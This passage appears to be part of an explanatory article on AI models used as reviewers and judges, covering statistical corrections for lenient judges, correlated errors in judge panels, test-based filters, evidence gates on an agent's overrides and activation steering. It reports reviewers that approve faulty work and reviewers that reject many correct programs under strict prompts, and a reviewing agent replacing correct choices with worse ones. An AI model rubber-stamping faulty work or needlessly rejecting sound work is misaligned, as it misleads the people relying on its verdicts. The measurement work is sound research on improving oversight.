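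More reasoning may have a similar effect without any change to the prompt. Fable 5's accuracy on *TASTE* rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved with effort both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time. On the maths solutions, switching on reasoning cut Qwen-27B's false rejections from 18.5% to 6.3% and Qwen-35B's from 23.2% to 5.9%.

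Mazaheri and Mazaheri caution against reading too much into those two drops, because the limit on answer length changed at the same time. Reasoning also used about 18 times as many output tokens, and the reviewers' context still influenced them. An earlier audit and repair lowered the remaining false rejections by 17% to 20%, about the same proportion as without reasoning.

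## Corrections that do not depend on wording

A team that knows its reviewer approves 75% of bad work can correct for this when it estimates how much of a batch is good. It can also combine several reviewers' votes, check verdicts against outside evidence such as test results, or change the model itself. Correcting the estimate does not change any individual verdict. The other remedies do, but some only move the threshold for approval, as stricter wording often does.

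### Correcting the estimate

The formula that gives the approval rate from the base rate, g, also works in reverse:

g = (approval rate − approval rate on bad work) ÷ (approval rate on good work − approval rate on bad work)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges. For example, a reviewer might approve 96% of good work and 75% of bad work. If it approves 85.5% of a batch, the formula gives (85.5 − 75) ÷ (96 − 75) = 0.5, so half of the batch is good.

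The divisor is Youden's J, here 0.21, so an error of one point in the approval rate becomes an error of nearly five points in g. The result can even be impossible, since an approval rate of 97% would imply that 105% of the work is good. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) got impossible results when it used a model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue it had only three labelled examples of items that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

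The correction therefore needs many labelled answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and about 200 labels give a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. But the example assumes an approval rate of 30%, which implies that none of the answers are correct, and the interval is narrower because it can't extend below zero. If half the answers were correct, their uncertainty formula would require about 640 labels for an interval that narrow, split equally between correct and wrong answers. The reviewer with a J of 0.21 would need about 3,900.

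Labelling a random sample of the same batch by hand would give an equally narrow interval with about 380 labels and no reviewer. For a single batch in which half the work is good, the correction beats hand labelling only if the reviewer is roughly 85% accurate or better on both good and bad work. The correction is mostly useful when one set of labels can serve many batches.

Reusing labels is safe only if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. Suppose a new batch comes from a stronger model whose mistakes are harder to spot, so the reviewer approves 85% of the bad work instead of 75%. If half the batch is good, the approval rate is 90.5%, and a correction using the old error rates would estimate that 74% of the batch is good.

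*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports shifts at least this large in practice. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it checked one model's answers and 0.09 when it checked another's. When labels from one model were reused for both, the corrected comparison confidently picked the wrong model as more accurate. On maths questions, the judge's J differed much less between the two models.

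Researchers often have to assume, without testing it, that a model's error rates are stable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a model's judgements of 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the error rates also apply to such pairs, which it describes as plausible but untested.

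Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the share of good work in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by comparing the reviewer's approval rates on the whole batch and on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the reviewer is unreliable, so a poor reviewer does little harm to the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. However, the method needs new labels for each model evaluated, and Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the batch.

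### Correcting many judges at once

Jain and colleagues extended the correction to all 14 of their code-feedback judges. Each judge had reviewed feedback from 14 models, which gave 196 approval rates. They used regression to find the values of 42 unknowns that best fit these rates: the share of each model's feedback that was valid, and each judge's approval rates on valid and invalid feedback.

Using approval rates alone, the regression tended to reproduce the judges' leniency, and its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. A penalty was therefore added for solutions that disagreed with the available human labels. One labelled set, meaning all the feedback from one model, reduced the error to that of the best voting rule, and five sets reduced it to 1.2 points. Labelling feedback from the five models added to an earlier dataset took about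 200 person-hours.

The 1.2 points is an average error, though Jain and colleagues call it a maximum. They had only six labelled sets, so they fitted the regression on five, tested it on the sixth, and averaged the errors over the six possible choices of test set. The models were also fairly similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their feedback valid. Ignoring the judges and guessing that the sixth model matched the average of the other five would have been wrong by about 2.3 points on average, so the regression roughly halved the error.

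The regression assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model it judges. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the rates could vary with problem difficulty or the type of mistake, and Fiedler's biology results show that the assumption can fail badly.

Even a perfect correction fixes only the average. For the earlier batch of 925 good items and 75 bad ones, the formula recovers the base rate of 92.5% but doesn't identify which 56 approvals are wrong. A corrected average works for comparing two models or tracking quality over time, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to merge a particular patch.

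### Combining several reviewers

Jain and colleagues compared a simple majority of their 14 judges with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its largest error in estimating the share of a model's feedback that was valid was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority.

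The veto applies a stricter threshold to the same votes. Each item's number of rejections is a score from 0 to 14, and lowering the number needed to reject an item doesn't change how the items rank. The veto's d' is about 1.2, slightly higher than the 1.1 of a typical single judge.

The veto's estimation error is small partly because its mistakes cancel out. At the reported rates, it would approve about 313 invalid items and reject about 248 valid ones, so its overall approval rate would be only about one percentage point too high. Jain and colleagues chose the four-vote rule using the human labels, so it may do less well on new data.

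No voting rule can catch a fault that every judge misses. If any single judge could veto an item, the panel would still approve the quarter of the invalid feedback that all 14 judges had approved, and it could reject up to 42% of the valid feedback.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much shared errors limit the accuracy of panels. If judges made mistakes independently, a majority would usually be more accurate than one judge. Their formula allows some items to be harder than others by drawing each item's chance of a correct vote from a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1). The average of these chances is the accuracy of a single judge, and their spread depends on the correlation between errors. The panel's predicted accuracy is the chance that more than half of its votes are correct, averaged over items.

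When the correlation is near 1, the judges are either almost always right or almost always wrong on nearly every item, so extra votes repeat the same answer. The table applies the formula to five judges that are each right 70% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.36 | 73% |
| 0.70 | 71% |

When Yang and colleagues sampled votes repeatedly from the same model, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading answer pairs. It was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The formula's median error in predicting panel accuracy was less than one percentage point on each of two datasets, while predictions that assumed independent votes were off by about 8 and 9 points.

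Their example of one, three and five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model is less convincing. Accuracy barely rose, from 46.3% to 47.5% and 48.2%, but because this model was right less than half the time, independent votes would have lowered five-vote accuracy to about 43%. The example therefore doesn't show that correlation prevented a gain.

Mixing models from different families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judges to check product labels for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. It estimated the number of independent votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. The 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total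 above 2.8. Even so, the panel did better than any of its members.

Two other studies found similar losses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. A panel can improve discernment if its members miss different faults, but otherwise the voting rule mostly sets the approval threshold.

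### Checking verdicts against evidence

Jin and Chen, whose full prompt made code reviewers reject so many correct programs, also built a filter to undo the damage. When a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. There are four possible outcomes:

- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary and the filter approves the original.
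- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also approves the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and lets the reviewer try again up to twice, with the failed tests as feedback. The rejection stands if this settles nothing.

The table gives averages over the five models, all with the full prompt.

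| Benchmark | False approvals, before | After | False rejections, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3.7% | 4.6% | 54.8% | 16.3% |
| MBPP | 4.4% | 4.5% | 69.0% | 28.9% |
| QuixBugs | 14.5% | 16.5% | 51.0% | 24.0% |

With the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while its false approvals rose from 1.9% to 3.1%, which raises d' from about 2.2 to 3.2. Lowering the approval threshold enough to get the same drop in false rejections would have added many more false approvals. The tests gave the system information about the program that the reviewer hadn't used.

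However, the filter relied on the benchmarks' own tests, which the correct programs should pass because they were the benchmarks' reference solutions. Someone with tests this good could run them on every program and might not need the reviewer to judge correctness. A project with few tests would depend mostly on the ones GPT-4o writes, so the gain would probably be smaller. Jin and Chen make a related point about QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow and the filter let more buggy programs through.

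The filter also does nothing about rubber-stamping, because it can only turn rejections into approvals. It should therefore never lower the false approval rate, but Gemini's rate on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%. This suggests that something else, such as random variation between runs, also affected the figures.

A system can also require evidence before a reviewer's verdict takes effect. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) gave one AI agent a choice of seven options. The agent had to satisfy a fixed constraint first and then choose the best option overall. A second agent reviewed the choice and recommended an option. Ali applied two rules to the same recommendations. Under broad override, the recommendation always replaced the original choice. Under the evidence gate, it did so only if the reviewer's record showed that the original choice broke the constraint and the replacement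 satisfied it, and a program confirmed this against the task data.

In the first set of tasks, broad override replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones for both small open models, while the gate kept all 96. The gate also kept almost all of the reviewers' successful repairs when the original choice broke the constraint.

By design, the gate blocks improvements to choices that are acceptable but not the best. In the first set of tasks, each model lost only a few improvements this way. In a second set, about choosing groups of public projects, the share of such cases that ended with the best option fell by 51 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 87.5 points for Mistral Small with the gate. The gate therefore suits rules that a program can check, such as a budget limit, but not work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

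The gate only limits which recommendations take effect; it doesn't improve the reviewer's judgment. Ali also tried to improve the reviewers by letting them explicitly choose to keep the original option, replace it or escalate the case. This had opposite effects on the two models. Qwen kept all 48 correct choices but also 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices with worse ones. Neither model ever escalated.

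A more detailed audit record did not consistently help either. When Ali required the reviewer to report how well its recommended option scored overall, Qwen found the best option in 17 of 288 cases, down from 23. Mistral found it in 34 cases, up from 24, but broke the constraint more often, and 38 of its 288 answers no longer fitted the required format. So a more detailed record isn't necessarily more reliable, and the gate worked because a program checked the record.

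### Changing the model

Anyone with access to a model's activations can change its strictness without changing the prompt. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, did this with models that check maths solutions by writing a paragraph about each step. They suspected that a model already leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes the paragraph, so they looked for this leaning in the activations at the preceding paragraph break.

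To find a direction in a model's activations that separates catching an error from missing it, researchers had the model review each of 500 faulty solutions 16 times. They kept the solutions where it sometimes caught the error and sometimes approved everything. They then took the average activations just before the model caught an error and subtracted the average activations just before it missed one. Adding this difference to the activations during a new review made the model stricter. On one set of maths problems, Qwen3-8B approved a third fewer faulty solutions at the best setting. A similar direction, built from correct solutions, made the model more lenient and cut false rejections by 56.5%.

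Pushing the reviewer toward strictness or leniency by the same amount on every solution mostly moved its threshold for approval. A stricter reviewer caught more faults but also rejected more correct solutions, and a more lenient one did the opposite.

The researchers got better results by choosing the direction separately for each solution. They trained a small probe to predict from the model's activations whether a solution was correct. Their method, VerifySteer, makes the reviewer stricter if the solution is probably wrong and more lenient if it is probably right. It makes no change at paragraph breaks where the activations already point the right way.

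One prompt in the table told the reviewer to be more critical. The ProcessBench figures are averages over its four sets of problems. Hard2Verify contains problems from leading maths competitions. A fault counts as located only if the reviewer named the first wrong step.

| Reviewer | Version | Faults located | Correct solutions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | Standard prompt | 12.0% | 85.5% |
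| | Critical prompt | 16.0% | 60.5% |
| | Critical prompt and VerifySteer | 19.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | Standard prompt | 55.2% | 82.2% |
| | Critical prompt | 60.6% | 83.2% |
| | Critical prompt and VerifySteer | 63.7% | 83.7% |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | Its own prompt | 28.5% | 76.2% |
| | VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% |

With VerifySteer, all three reviewers located more faults and approved more correct solutions. Changing the threshold alone wouldn't usually improve both, so the reviewers seem to have become better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones. The improvement probably comes from the probe, which learned from labelled solutions to use information in the activations that the verdicts didn't fully reflect. However, on Hard2Verify, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering had a 3.5-point higher rate of locating faults than with the critical prompt,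 but a 2.4-point lower rate of approving correct solutions.

The critical prompt made the smaller Qwen model locate slightly more faults but reject far more correct solutions. The larger Qwen model improved slightly on both measures, so critical wording can help some reviewers. But Zhou and colleagues found that prompts tuned for one benchmark didn't transfer well to another.

Training a model to review can also shift its threshold for approval. FARE-20B is a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B further trained on 2.5 million evaluation examples. On Hard2Verify, it located 28.5% of the faults, up from 19.0% for the original model, but approved 76.2% of the correct solutions, down from 90.5%.

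Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges to ignore misleading features such as length, confident wording and attractive formatting by adding training examples in which the worse of two answers had one of these features. They then measured how often adding such a feature to the worse answer in a test pair turned a judge's correct choice into a wrong one. For Qwen2.5-7B, this rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. Because the judge had to choose between two answers, its accuracy measures how well it can tell a better answer from a worse one.

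The improvement was narrow. Accuracy on unaltered pairs rose only from 71.8% to 72.1%. The judge also did better on several general benchmarks, but the same training without the misleading examples produced similar gains.

The trained judge was also more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the unaltered ones (72.1%). It may have learned to penalize the misleading features, which would help on this test because the worse answer usually had them. A fairer test would also include pairs where the better answer is the longer or more confident one. The study included no approve-or-reject decisions, so it doesn't show whether this training reduces rubber-stamping.

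### Testing a reviewer before relying on it

All of these remedies require samples of work whose quality is already known, to set them up or to check that they help. A team can test its own reviewer in six steps.

1. Collect good and bad items that people have judged independently, and mix them unmarked into ordinary work. Include real faults from past projects, because planted ones may be easier to catch. With 100 bad items, a measured false approval rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and with 400 items about 4 points.

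2. Report the false approval rate and the false rejection rate separately, with their margins of error. Count unusable answers separately too. In a test of debates between judges, Yang and colleagues' software treated an unreadable first answer as a vote for the first option and kept no record of how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the change in accuracy came from the debate.

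3. Run the same prompt twice to measure random variation, then try a few paraphrases, a stricter version and a more lenient one on the same items. If a stricter prompt lowers false approvals but raises false rejections, calculate d' to see whether it did more than move the threshold.

4. Test the reviewer under the conditions in which it will work, with the same agent logs, earlier conversation and batch size.

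5. Choose the prompt, cutoff or voting rule on one half of the labelled items and measure the error rates on the other half. Otherwise the chosen version will tend to look better than it is.

6. Repeat the test when the reviewing model changes or when the work comes from a new source, since the old error rates may no longer apply.
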